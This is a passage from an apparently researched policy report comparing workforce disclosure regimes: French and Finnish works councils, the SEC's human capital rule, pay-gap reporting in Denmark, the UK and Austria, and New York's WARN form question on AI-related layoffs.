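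Consultation therefore slows individual projects in France, where employers have to wait, but there is little evidence that it reduces how much technology companies use in the long run, or that representation protects many jobs from automation. The reduction in dismissals in Finland came during a recession, when firms were short of customers, and may not carry over to a profitable company that wants to replace people with AI.

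### Whether information would be enough on its own

The French cases suggest that information alone often does little to change an employer's plans. The company in the first Nanterre case, France Télévisions and CS Group all told the CSE about the technology, and all three kept to their plans until the CSE sued or a judge ordered them to stop. France Télévisions and CS Group argued in court that they didn't have to consult the CSE on these tools, and the company in the Nanterre case said the same until the CSE sued. If the law had required only information, the rollouts could have gone ahead.

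The cases may understate what information achieves, because employers that respond to questions informally don't get sued. Information also triggered the disputes. France Télévisions' platform had been running for months, but the CSE demanded a consultation only after the company told it in February 2025 that the platform would be extended to everyone.

The Finnish results suggest that information may matter more. The 1991 law was meant mainly to improve communication between employees and management, and Harju and colleagues think that sharing information raised productivity. However, the representatives could also question managers and respond to them in person, which readers of a published report can't do. None of these studies compares workplaces where representatives have only a right to information with those where they can also insist on consultation, so the effects of information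 and consultation remain hard to separate.

A disadvantage of consultation, compared with a public report, is that it can keep people outside the company from learning about automation plans. Under the EU directive, representatives can't pass on what an employer has legitimately told them in confidence, and in Germany a works council member who reveals a business secret can go to prison for up to a year. A council might learn of an automation plan long before any layoffs and bargain over it privately, while the local employment office and people training for the same occupation hear nothing.

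## The SEC's human capital disclosure rule

Since November 2020, companies listed in the United States have had to describe their workforce in their annual reports, which anyone can read, whereas works councils often learn of an employer's plans in confidence. The rule led companies to write far more about their employees, but it let them choose what to include. There is hardly any evidence that it changed how they hire, train or replace people.

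### What companies have to describe

Regulation S-K sets out what listed companies must tell investors outside their financial statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, amended it in August 2020 by a 3–2 vote, according to Jones Day's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Certain Disclosure Requirements* (2020). The new text of Item 101(c), reproduced in National Law Review's *Public Company Alert*, requires companies to describe their "human capital resources", including the number of employees and any workforce measures or objectives they focus on in managing the business.

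Companies must disclose all this information only if it is material to understanding the business as a whole. The SEC treats a fact as material if it would very likely matter to a reasonable investor. Suppose an insurer with 20,000 employees and a yearly profit of $1 billion replaces its 60-person claims department, 0.3 percent of its staff, with AI. If each of those employees costs $80,000 a year, the insurer saves $4.8 million, or about 0.5 percent of profit. It could reasonably leave this out of its annual report, even though closing the department might require 60 days' notice under the WARN Act.

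The SEC deliberately left the content of these disclosures open. In *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), it declined to define human capital or to require figures on turnover or on part-time and contract workers. It named the attraction, development and retention of staff as possible subjects, but stressed that these were "not mandates". It argued that the right measures differ between industries and change over time, and that standard figures wouldn't guarantee comparability because companies calculate them differently. It had also proposed dropping the old requirement to report the number of employees, but kept it after some commenters objected.

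A company must still disclose its turnover if the figure is material, but management decides whether it is. An outsider who finds no turnover figure in a company's report can't tell whether the company considers it unimportant, doesn't track it or would rather not disclose it.

Two annual reports for 2020 show how much disclosure could vary under the same rule. EXL Service, an outsourcing and analytics company, gave only the overall percentages of women and of "racially/ethnically diverse individuals" among its staff. Eastern Bankshares, a Boston bank, published tables of its workforce by gender and race, with breakdowns by seniority and for new hires. Readers could use these tables to check whether the bank's recruitment was changing its workforce, which was almost impossible with EXL's figures.

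### What companies wrote

The disclosures quickly got longer. Batish and colleagues (2021), whose study the CHRO Association summarizes, examined the first 100 annual reports that companies worth at least $1 billion filed under the rule. The typical passage on employees grew from 84 words to 782, though 20 percent of companies made no material change.

Demers, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Corporate Human Capital Disclosures*, used software to analyze the human capital disclosures of more than 3,600 companies, nearly all that filed in the rule's first year. Sixteen percent of the companies wrote fewer than 100 words. The disclosures contained few numbers and were considerably more positive in tone than the rest of the companies' business descriptions. Companies that depended most on their employees' skills wrote even more positive disclosures, but these were no more informative.

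Over that first year, the disclosures became longer, more positive and more alike, but not more specific. Demers and colleagues conclude that companies learned boilerplate from earlier filers. That is plausible, but each company appears only once in their data, so the trend is a difference between early and later filers, not a change observed within any one company.

*Human Capital Disclosures* (Bourveau, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) counted workforce figures, rather than words, in 12,356 annual reports that 2,395 companies filed between 2018 and 2023. The count included every workforce figure except total headcount.

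| Share of companies whose annual report included | Before the rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| A heading with the words "human capital" | Under 1% | Over 85% |
| At least one figure beyond headcount | 40% | 72% |
| A breakdown of staff, such as by business segment or contract | 34% | 40% |
| A diversity figure | Under 2% | 35% (2023) |
| A recruitment or turnover figure | Under 2% | 20% |
| A figure that a private standard setter recommends for the industry | 9% | 25% |

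The rule almost certainly caused much of the overall increase. The share of companies giving a figure was flat for three years, jumped in the first reports under the rule, and then leveled off. The rule's effect on individual topics is harder to determine, because the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests had also made turnover and diversity more important to investors.

Companies already had to report some of these figures, such as injury rates or staff by race and gender, to other federal agencies. Almost no company included any of them in its annual report before the rule, but nearly 40 percent did by 2023. An automation disclosure rule couldn't rely on existing figures in this way, because few employers already have a count of the jobs that AI has replaced.

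Companies in the same industry also tended to report different measures. For 98 percent of the measures that the standard setter recommended for particular industries, fewer than three-quarters of companies in the relevant industry reported the measure. The research firm Intelligize reviewed more than 400 filings and found that few companies gave meaningful numbers "even when they had those numbers at hand", according to Law360's *Most Firms Withhold Hard Data In Human Capital Disclosures*. Intelligize still thought most companies had made a sincere effort.

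### Why some companies stay silent

In theory, investors can force companies to disclose by assuming the worst of those that don't. Suppose four companies have injury rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per 100 workers, and investors at first assume that a company that reports nothing is average, at 2.5. The two safest companies gain by publishing their rates. Investors then work out that the other two average 3.5, so the company with a rate of 3 publishes as well, and investors can infer that the one remaining company has the highest rate.

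Bourveau and colleagues found no sign of this. Companies with worse safety records were less likely to publish safety figures. Each additional percentage point in the injury rate was associated with a 4.5-point lower chance of publishing them. A company may withhold its figures because they are bad or because it operates in many countries and can't easily collect them. Investors who can't tell which have less reason to assume the worst. Companies would have additional innocent reasons to say nothing about AI, since many have no firm plan and others don't want competitors to learn of theirs.

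The researchers also interviewed 20 people involved in workforce reporting at 16 companies. Interviewees at 15 companies said they used the rule's flexibility to present their workforce favorably. At 12, they were unwilling to publish information that made the company look bad. The head of human resources at a chemicals company asked, "Why would you air dirty laundry?" Interviewees at half the companies worried that publishing a figure once would commit them to publishing it every year.

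Companies are also less willing to disclose when they are unsure how people will react. Those that mentioned more US states in their annual reports were less likely to give diversity figures, and nine of the 16 companies said that operating in states with different politics made them more reluctant. Companies could be reluctant to disclose automation plans for the same reason, because shareholders may welcome a plan that employees and local politicians hate.

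### Whether investors or employers responded

It isn't clear that investors made much use of the new information. In a 2022 version of their study, Bourveau and colleagues found that workforce figures became more relevant to investors only in some industries, and only for figures considered financially material there. *The Effects of Human Capital Disclosures on Professional Investors’ Assessments* reports an experiment in which professional investors sought out workforce information when judging a company's risk. This suggests that investors want such information, but not that companies' disclosures were good enough to meet that demand. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Regulated Human Capital Disclosures* (2022), 20 percent of the 656 letters in an SEC consultation on climate disclosure mentioned human capital, a year after the rule was meant to have addressed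 it.

There is even less evidence on how employers acted. Demers and colleagues measured the language of the disclosures, and Bourveau and colleagues counted the figures in them. In another early study, Arif, Yoon and Zhang (2022) also focused on the text. None of these researchers tested whether companies trained more people, kept them longer or invested differently because of the rule.

Haslag, Sensoy and White, in *Human Capital Disclosure and Workforce Turnover*, compared companies' disclosures with actual employee movements. When the number of people joining or leaving changed, companies changed how much they wrote about turnover and in what tone, especially if most of their staff were highly skilled. This suggests the disclosures contain some real information. But the study tests whether workforce changes affect what companies write, while an automation disclosure rule is supposed to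 affect what companies do by requiring them to disclose it.

Haslag and colleagues also compared the 2020 rule with a 2005 rule that required companies to describe the risks they faced. Both rules led companies to write more about turnover, but their tone became more cautionary under the 2005 rule and more positive under the 2020 rule. If lawmakers asked employers for a general description of how they use AI, employers would probably write a good deal about productivity and retraining and little about lost jobs.

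Choi, Li and Macciocchi's *Human Capital Disclosure and Labor Market Outcomes* comes closest to showing a change in conduct. It compares job postings by public companies with postings by similar large private companies, which the rule doesn't cover. Public companies added more information about diversity, equity and inclusion to their postings after the rule. The University of Miami's *Research examines how corporate workforce messaging shapes recruiting* (2026) suggests that the rule may have reshaped how companies compete for talent. The comparison with private companies is a strength, though public companies may have been under more pressure over diversity at the time for other reasons. Job postings are also still messages about the workforce, and a change in them doesn't show whether the companies hired different people.

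Mining provides better evidence that disclosure to investors can change conditions at work. A 2010 US law required publicly listed mine owners to include their safety records in their reports to investors, although the same records were already on a government website. Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that safety citations and injuries then fell at these mines, compared with mines whose owners were not listed. Investors apparently paid more attention to the records once they appeared in the reports.

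The mining law, however, specifies exactly what companies must report, and nobody wants more injuries. The human capital rule specifies little, and investors disagree about what counts as a good workforce figure. Shareholders might even reward the companies that replace the most staff with AI.

### Attempts to require figures

Investors had asked for a stricter rule than the one the SEC adopted in 2020. The Human Capital Management Coalition, a group of institutional investors with more than $4 trillion under management, petitioned the SEC in 2017. According to Quartz, the coalition wants every company to report its labor costs, turnover, workforce diversity, and number of full-time, part-time and contract workers. One former company lawyer told Quartz that the first reports under the SEC's rule were "lawyer gobbledygook". Georgiev (2025), in *Human Capital Disclosure & Corporate Governance*,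 calls the rule long overdue and notes that critics objected from the outset to its modest scope and lax design.

In 2022 a group of academics and former SEC officials filed another petition, this time asking that companies report how much they spend on their workforce and how much of that is investment. The SEC already had a stronger rule on its agenda. In September 2023 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that all companies report a fixed set of workforce figures, but the SEC never proposed the stronger rule.

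Business groups opposed fixed figures mainly because they would cost money to collect and might not be useful to investors. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Adopts Disclosure Rule on Human Capital Management* (2020) quotes the US Chamber of Commerce welcoming the flexible approach. Some multinationals would face substantial costs. Ten of the 16 companies that Bourveau and colleagues interviewed said that differing national laws made uniform data hard to collect, and some interviewees put the cost of a single worldwide personnel system in the tens of millions of dollars. Cost is a weaker objection to basic figures for US staff, because employers already have to count them for payroll and tax.

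Companies also feared helping their competitors. When the SEC consulted on its 2019 proposal, one commenter wanted protection for companies that disclosed sensitive forward-looking information about business strategy. The SEC refused because it thought companies already had enough freedom to describe their strategy without revealing anything harmful. That reasoning wouldn't hold for a rule that required companies to detail their plans to replace workers with AI. A rival could learn a lot from the tasks, dates and suppliers in such a plan, but much less from a count of jobs already replaced.

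The European Union's approach is more prescriptive. Its workforce reporting standard, adopted in 2023, includes figures for headcount by gender and country, permanent and temporary staff, and the number of employees who left during the year. Companies still assess what is material, but they must consider effects on people as well as on their own finances. Replacing 60 claims handlers could therefore be material even if it barely changed an insurer's profit. The standard also covers job losses that a company's plans to cut emissions may cause, and that provision could be a model for a rule on automation plans.

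The EU narrowed these requirements before most companies had to follow them. Under changes agreed in December 2025, the requirements apply only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The EU also set out to require fewer figures. The standard is too new, and its coverage has changed too much, for anyone to know whether requiring fixed figures affects how European companies treat their staff.

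The 2020 rule is still in force, but the SEC now seems more likely to cut it than to strengthen it. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, announced a comprehensive review of the regulation and warned against burying shareholders in immaterial information. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists the human capital requirement among the possible cuts.

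The SEC planned to propose broader changes to its disclosure rules in October 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2026). Lynn (2026), in *Back to School Edition*, called that date very ambitious and expected no change in the requirements before the middle of 2027. In November, the SEC proposed cutting back what companies disclose about executive pay, in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), but that proposal would not change Item 101. As of early December, the SEC did not appear to have proposed the broader changes.

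### What investors can learn about AI and jobs

Item 101(c) doesn't mention AI, but a large enough automation plan could belong in an annual report. A target for reducing staff through AI is a workforce objective if managers use it to run the business. If the plan materially changes a business strategy the company has already disclosed, the SEC expects an update. Another part of Regulation S-K covers known events that will materially change the relationship between a company's costs and revenues, which could include replacing much of the workforce with software. A plan can do serious harm to one occupation or town and still be too small to meet any of these tests.

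A company's headcount may be more useful than anything it writes about AI, because headcount falls when the company stops replacing people who leave. WARN notices don't cover those losses, but a reader who also knew how many people left could estimate them. If a company starts the year with 10,000 employees, 1,000 leave, and it ends the year with 9,400, it must have hired 400 and left 600 vacancies unfilled. The European standard includes both headcount and the number of people who left. In the United States, only about one company in five gives any figure on recruitment or turnover.

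Even the full calculation wouldn't show that AI caused a fall in headcount. The company might have lost customers, sold a subsidiary or moved the work to a contractor. The calculation would also leave out jobs lost at outside contractors. A breakdown by occupation would help. If only the number of claims handlers fell while claims kept rising, weak demand would be hard to accept as the explanation.

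Companies may well be more open about automation with investors than with labor agencies. Employers in New York have mostly left automation out of their layoff notices, yet many hiring managers admit to playing up AI because stakeholders like it. None of the studies of the SEC rule compares annual reports with layoff notices. The data in the two largest studies end in 2021 and 2023, before US employers were blaming AI for many job cuts.

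Researchers could match the two kinds of document by company and date, but not every difference between them would be a contradiction. An annual report covers the whole business and often looks years ahead, while a layoff notice concerns particular jobs at one site. A company could truthfully tell investors that AI will shrink its workforce and also truthfully tell the state that it closed a warehouse because a lease ran out. A mismatch would be suspicious if the annual report credited AI with savings in a named department and the layoff notice for that department didn't mention AI.

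## Pay-gap reporting and its measured effects

Requiring employers to report the gap between men's and women's pay has changed how some firms behave, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any other workforce disclosure. The gap narrowed in Denmark and the United Kingdom, but mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. A similar rule in Austria had almost no effect.

### Why these rules are easier to evaluate

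Pay-gap laws prescribe which figures employers must publish, whereas the SEC lets US companies choose which workforce figures to publish. In the United Kingdom, every covered employer has to publish the percentage difference between men's and women's hourly pay, both mean and median, as of the same day each year, so readers can compare employers directly.

The laws also apply only to firms above a certain size, so researchers can compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it. Governments already collect pay data from both groups for other purposes, which gives researchers a baseline from before the law. None of the three main studies found firms bunching just below the threshold to avoid reporting, which would have distorted the comparison.

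*Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2019) covers Denmark, *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) covers the United Kingdom, and *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) covers Austria.

| | Denmark | United Kingdom | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the figures | Employees | Anyone | Employees |
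| Employees at the firms compared | 20–34 and 35–50 | Within 50 of the 250 threshold | 75–149 and 150–225 |
| Change in the pay gap | Down 2 points (13%) | Down 3 points (19%) | None detected |
| Men's pay, relative to firms that don't report | 1.7 points less growth | 2.9% lower | No significant change |
| Women's pay, relative to firms that don't report | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

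### Denmark

Since January 2007, Danish employers with at least 35 staff have had to give employee representatives yearly wage statistics for men and women. Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that this slowed men's pay growth by 1.7 percentage points. They followed the same people at the same firms from 2003 to 2008, so changes in who worked there couldn't explain the result. They also tested false thresholds at other firm sizes and found average effects close to zero, which makes it unlikely that the estimate reflects some other change affecting larger firms. A second method, which looks only at the jump at 35 employees, gave a smaller estimate of 1.1 points.

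Covered firms did hire more women, and women's chances of promotion rose by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points relative to men's. Under the second method, the promotion result held up, but the hiring result was no longer statistically significant.

Firms' profits didn't detectably change when men's raises slowed. The average wage fell by 2.8 percent, but sales per employee fell by 2.7 percent. Productivity may have fallen because women who learned that they earned less than their colleagues, and men whose raises had shrunk, worked less hard. The fall in productivity is the least certain of these findings, since it was much smaller and statistically insignificant under the second method.

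Men's wages began to fall behind in 2006, after parliament passed the law but before it came into force. Managers therefore seem to have acted before employees had any statistics, as some US factories did with toxic emissions. Bennedsen and colleagues also suggest that firms may have expected stricter equal-pay laws to follow. An AI disclosure rule could have a similar early effect, which a study would miss if it used the first year of filings as its baseline.

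### The United Kingdom

The British law covers about 10,500 employers, which account for 40 percent of employment. Since 2018 they have had to publish their pay-gap figures on their own websites and a government site, and newspapers name those with the largest gaps. An employer that doesn't publish risks an unlimited fine, but there is no penalty for having a large gap. Before the law, only a third of the employers in a government survey had ever calculated their pay gap, and 3 percent had published it, so many managers probably hadn't known the figures either.

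Before the reporting law, men at the covered firms that Blundell and colleagues studied earned about £16 an hour and women about £13.50. The law left men's pay 2.9 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 46p an hour, which is enough to explain nearly all the narrowing of the pay gap. Men's pay still rose, but more slowly, with less growth in bonuses and, in 2019, fewer promotions. The law had little effect on women's pay.

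These results describe people who stayed with the same employer. When the researchers included hiring and departures, the narrowing of the gap was smaller and statistically insignificant. It also lost significance when they compared firms within 100 employees of the threshold, or classified firms by their size in 2014 instead of 2015. The slowdown in men's pay remained significant in both checks. It is therefore fairly clear that the law slowed pay growth for men who stayed, but less clear that it narrowed the gap across whole workforces.

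An earlier version of the research, *Pay Transparency and Cracks in the Glass Ceiling* (Duchini, Simion and Turrell, 2020), reported that the law made women 5 percent more likely to work in better-paid occupations. It also found signs that employers had made their job advertisements more appealing to women. The 2024 paper, which merges that study with separate work by Blundell, found only weak signs of a shift toward better-paid occupations and no robust change in whether advertisements stated the pay.

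The published figures changed little. The average gap in mean pay was about 14 percent in the first year and 13 percent five years later, while the gap in median pay stayed at 12 to 13 percent. Researchers found an effect only because they could compare firms that report with firms that don't. Trends in automation filings could be just as misleading, either understating or overstating the effect of disclosure.

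It is unclear why British firms responded. Blundell and colleagues favor public pressure as the explanation. They found that firms that spent heavily on advertising closed up to 34 percent of their gap while the others closed none, though that difference could be due to chance. Firms with larger gaps did slightly worse in polls of women and employees, losing 9 or 10 places out of 1,342 when their gap was one standard deviation larger. Investors reacted only briefly. Duchini and colleagues found that share prices fell about 0.35 percent relative to expectations in the three days after publication, an effect that faded after the fourth day.

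Job applicants may matter more. According to LSE's *Gender pay gap closes by one fifth after reporting introduced* (2021), women looking for work would accept 4.9 percent less pay to avoid an employer with a large gender pay gap, while the gap didn't affect men's willingness to take a job. Applicants might also avoid an employer that was rapidly automating their occupation, and they would have more reason to, since their own jobs would be at risk.

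### Austria

Austria introduced pay reports in 2011 for firms with more than 1,000 employees and by 2014 had extended them to firms with more than 150. The reports are more detailed than British ones because they break pay down by occupation as well as gender, though they leave out managers. Employees can read the reports but may not disclose their contents outside the firm, except when consulting their unions and legal advocates.

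Gulyas and colleagues used social security records on 1.2 million workers, which allowed much more precise estimates than the British survey data. They could rule out a narrowing of the pay gap by more than 0.4 percentage points. The records show daily pay but not hours, so they could have missed a change in hourly pay if hours had also changed. Employers produced the reports, and 71 percent of the works council members in one survey found them informative, so neglect of the reports is unlikely to explain the lack of a larger effect.

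The secrecy of the reports may be part of the reason. About 10 percentage points of Austria's pay gap arise because men tend to work at better-paying firms, and women can't use secret reports to find those firms. The reports may also have shown smaller pay differences within occupations than employees feared. Staff became 9 percent less likely to leave covered firms in a given year, which could mean the reports reassured them.

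But Denmark's reports are internal too, and the gap narrowed there. Gulyas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the difference between the two countries. *The Austrian Pay Transparency Law and the Gender Wage Gap* (Böheim and Gust, 2021) also found no overall effect, though at larger firms the pay of newly hired women rose relative to that of newly hired men. New staff negotiate their pay when they join, so firms may find it easiest to respond then.

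### The ratio of chief executive to worker pay

Since 2018, US listed companies have had to disclose the ratio of their chief executive's pay to their median employee's. This single figure attracts headlines, but Biddle (2022) describes research at the University at Buffalo which found that chief executives' average total pay didn't change. Companies instead changed the mix of pay, limiting the stock awards and perks most likely to attract bad press.

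The ratio often reflects a company's line of business more than its generosity. In the first year, Marathon Petroleum's chief executive earned 935 times the median employee's pay, compared with 108 times at Valero, another oil refiner. Tulane University's *Researchers say stakeholders respond to voluntary CEO pay ratio disclosures* (2022) explains that Marathon's calculation included thousands of workers, many of them part-time, at a chain of convenience stores it also owned. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The CEO Pay Ratio* (2018) reports an average ratio of 36 at companies with fewer than 500 employees and 337 at those with more than 10,000. Companies with high ratios also tended to have more of their staff overseas.

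A hypothetical company has 600 office workers who earn $80,000 each and a chief executive who earns $10 million, so its ratio of chief executive pay to median employee pay is 125. It then opens shops and hires 700 part-time workers at $15,000 each. The median employee is now a shop worker, and the ratio rises to 667. If the company later replaces all 700 with AI or hands the shops to a contractor, the ratio falls back to 125. A falling ratio can therefore reflect job losses rather than fairer pay.

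Companies also have some choice in the calculation. *Spinning the CEO Pay Ratio Disclosure* (Boone, Starkweather and White, 2019) found that companies with higher ratios tended to use more of the exemptions that affect the employee pay figure, and that they wrote longer explanations with more spin. So even when a rule requires a number, companies may surround an unflattering one with the kind of prose that fills human capital disclosures.

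Pan and colleagues (2022) found that investors shifted their portfolios in response to high CEO pay ratios. The evidence on employees conflicts. *The Saliency of the CEO Pay Ratio* finds that employees' satisfaction with their pay dropped within 15 days of the disclosure of a high ratio. *CEO Pay Ratio Disclosures and Changes in Employee Pay Satisfaction* uses Glassdoor ratings and finds that satisfaction rose after disclosure. Both could be right, since the first result concerns high ratios and the second is an average across firms. Employees also learn what the median worker earns, and some may be pleased to find that they earn more.

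### Reaching the target by another route

An employer can narrow its reported pay gap by paying women more or by giving men smaller raises. Danish and British firms mostly gave men smaller raises, which costs less. Whether that is a failure depends on the law's purpose. Austria's government explicitly wanted to raise women's pay, while Britain's talked mainly about closing gaps.

Little of this looks like cheating. Bennedsen and colleagues checked whether Danish firms had hired highly paid women or dismissed highly paid men to improve their statistics, and found no sign of it. The extra promotions for women were also what supporters of such laws hope for. Firms seem to have actually changed their pay practices, mostly in the way that cost them least.

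A penalty tied to the reported figure may strengthen companies' response, but it still gives them a reason to look for the cheapest way to improve that figure. France scores companies out of 100 on gender equality and fines those that stay below 75 for three years. In a student paper, *Is French Gender Pay Gap Transparency Legislation Effective?*, Vorster (2025) finds that firms improved their scores to avoid the fines.

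If employers had to report how many people they laid off because of AI, the easiest way to lower that number would often be to stop hiring. Pay-gap reports could even encourage some automation, because an employer that automated low-paid office jobs held mostly by women would usually report a narrower gap.

### Whether a number is enough

The studies support only a weaker version of the claim that disclosure works when it requires a number and fails when it allows a narrative. Austria required more detailed figures than Britain but saw no measured effect, and the US pay ratio, which is a single number, did not change executive pay. Denmark let employers replace the statistics with an internal report on equal pay that included an action plan, so the Danish estimates combine the effects of figures and narrative.

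No study cited here compares firms that had to publish a number with similar firms that had to write a description. Rules that require numbers may also seem more effective partly because their effects are easier to study. If a narrative rule had led some firms to retrain more staff, researchers would have struggled to detect it without a firm-size threshold or baseline data.

What happens after disclosure seems to matter at least as much as the disclosure itself. Bennedsen and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which publishing university salaries narrowed the gender pay gap, mainly at universities with unionized faculty. The US chemical data sheets also helped mostly in unionized workplaces.

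### A matching figure for automation

The obvious equivalent of a pay gap would be the number of jobs that AI has replaced. Employers can calculate a pay gap from payroll records, though some British firms still mistakenly entered their bonus gap as an amount of money instead of a percentage. No record shows the number of jobs replaced, because it depends on how many people the employer would have employed without AI.

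An insurer that introduces AI could honestly report 5, 15 or 45 jobs replaced, depending on how it counts. Suppose it has 60 claims handlers who deal with 60,000 claims a year. A year after it introduces AI, 45 handlers deal with 90,000. The insurer employs 15 fewer people, so it could report 15. At the old pace, 90,000 claims would have needed 90 handlers, which gives 45. The insurer might reply that it won the extra business only because AI had cut its prices. In that case, 30 of those 45 jobs would never have existed, and the count returns to 15. If it had also moved some claims to a contractor with 10 staff, it could argue for 5.

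Pay-gap laws avoid arguments about causes by not requiring employers to report them. The British figure is the difference between men's and women's average pay, and it doesn't separate discrimination from differences in occupation or experience. Readers can interpret the figure, and the employer can explain it. An automation rule could do the same by requiring employers to report headcount, hires, departures and contract workers for each occupation on a fixed date. Reporting the amount of work done would also be useful, though it is much easier to count for claims handlers than for lawyers.

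Even counting people by occupation takes some preparation. Danish firms often lacked the official occupation codes and ignored the instruction to break down their statistics by code. Austria largely avoided the problem by making employers use the job categories in collective agreements, which cover almost every worker. Most private US employers have no such agreement, so the government would have to supply the categories and check how employers applied them.

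Publicity would also have a less predictable effect on automation than on pay gaps, because few people openly defend a large gender pay gap, but shareholders may welcome a fall in the number of claims handlers.

Planned AI substitution is even harder to report than pay gaps, because payroll records cover only what has already happened. A regulator could compare an employer's forecast with its headcount a year later. But if an insurer said it would replace 60 people and replaced only 20, the regulator couldn't tell from the figures whether the insurer had forecast carelessly or had kept the other 40 because of the disclosure.

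## New York's layoff form and the missing automation reports

In March 2025, New York became the first US state to ask employers whether automation had contributed to a mass layoff. Employers answer by ticking a box and don't have to say how many jobs were replaced. No employer is known to have ticked it. This is partly because AI accounted for few layoffs in 2025, but it is hard to believe that technology played no part in any of the layoffs at more than 160 companies.

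### The question on the form

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025. At the time, the evidence on how many workers AI was replacing was largely anecdotes and speculation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*. Hochul wanted real-world data, HR Dive reports.

New York's labor department added a question about automation to the form that employers already used for layoff notices. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and then name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

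New York requires employers to give notice of many fairly small layoffs. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 860-A*, private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees must file if closing a site, or a unit within it, eliminates the jobs of at least 25 full-time employees within 30 days. If nothing closes, they must file when they lay off at least 250 people at one site, or at least 25 who make up a third of its staff. They must send the notice 90 days ahead to the workers, the labor department and several local bodies, according to *Section 860-B* (2021).

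Neither section explicitly requires a notice to give the cause of a layoff. As of March 2024, the state's regulation on the contents of notices, *Section 921-2.3* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, didn't either, but it did require "any additional information required by the commissioner" of labor. That probably gave the department enough authority to add the question without a new law.

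This clause covers only the notice to the department. The notice to workers must include other information relevant to their separation, such as severance terms, but the regulation doesn't specifically require a reason. An employer could tick the box for the state and leave AI out of the letters to its staff. Those workers wouldn't learn that other employers might soon cut the same job, which they would most need to know before deciding whether to retrain.

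### No ticks in the box

WIRED reported in February 2026 that some 162 employers had filed about 750 notices since the change, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and that none had marked automation. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* reports that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools. National Law Review found the same result in May. In December, Giella still reported no notices citing AI but gave no new count of filings, so the result is less certain for the second half of 2026.

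A short calculation gives a sense of how surprising this is. Suppose automation contributed to layoffs at 5 percent of 160 employers, and every one of them reported it. The chance of seeing no reports would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 160 times, or about 1 in 3,700. If the true share was 1 percent, the chance would be 1 in 5. Honest reporting therefore fits the result only if automation contributed to layoffs at no more than about 2 percent of these employers. (The calculation treats each employer as independent, which isn't quite right, since companies in the same industry tend to automate at the same time.)

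### Why Challenger's count is so much higher

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, by contrast, attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, though the two sources measure different things.

| | New York's form | Challenger's count |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One state | The whole country |
| What it covers | Layoffs and closings that require notice | Announced plans to cut jobs |
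| Timing | 90 days before the job losses | Whenever the company announces the plan |
| Main audience for the stated reason | A state agency | Investors, staff and the press |

The periods also differ, because most of the New York notices that WIRED counted date from 2025, when Challenger attributed a much smaller share of cuts to AI. Challenger counted 1,170,821 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*) and attributed 54,694 of them, just under 5 percent, to AI. At that share, about 1,300 of the 28,300 New York workers would have lost their jobs to AI. One or two large employers could account for all of them, so the gap is much smaller than a comparison of zero with 21 percent suggests.

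AI cuts also come in bursts. Challenger counted 38,579 in May 2026, according to CME Group (2026). It counted 20,992 in November, more than 16 times October's figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Together, the two months account for 42 percent of the total for the year so far. A few large announcements can cause a burst, and most of the cuts can easily fall outside any one state.

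Some of these announcements concern jobs that won't disappear for years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and CFi.CN reports that it plans to do this through automation. Any layoff notices will come later, in the states where the jobs are, and there will be none for people who retire and aren't replaced. CME Group advises caution with Challenger's figures partly because they don't separate near-term cuts from more distant ones.

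Challenger's state figures don't solve the problem. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the country in November with 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If the company's plan explains much of that jump, the state figures partly reflect where companies are based rather than where people will lose their jobs.

A company can also make a large AI-related cut nationwide without having to notify New York. Suppose it announces 4,000 layoffs because of AI, including 40 at a New York office with 200 staff. Those 40 people are 20 percent of the office and fewer than 250, so the company doesn't have to file a notice there. It would have to file if it laid off 70 people at that office, or 35 percent.

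Employers have different reasons to mention AI in each source, even when both include the same layoff. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, linked a cut of about 40 percent of its workforce to AI in a public post quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He stressed that the business was strong and that AI tools allowed smaller teams. Investors may welcome that message, but a company gains nothing by repeating it to a labor department. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company Onwards HR sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg that explicitly blaming AI carried "real reputational risk," according to the company's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

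### Whether AI was really absent

Many of the New York layoffs probably had nothing to do with AI. The reasons employers gave included bankruptcy, the end of a contract, the sale of the business and relocation, according to National Law Review.

A survey from the same region also suggests that AI layoffs were rare in 2025. Abel, Deitz and colleagues (2025) at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in and around the state for *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* About 1 percent of responding service firms and no manufacturers reported laying off workers because of AI in the previous six months. These firms had less reason than Block to impress investors, and less reason than a company filing a layoff notice to worry about publicity.

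But this 1 percent is a share of all the firms that answered, including those that laid off nobody, while every company that files a layoff notice has decided to cut jobs. If one in ten of the surveyed firms had laid people off for any reason, AI would have played a part at 10 percent of those firms. At that rate, at least one of 160 employers answering honestly would almost certainly have reported it.

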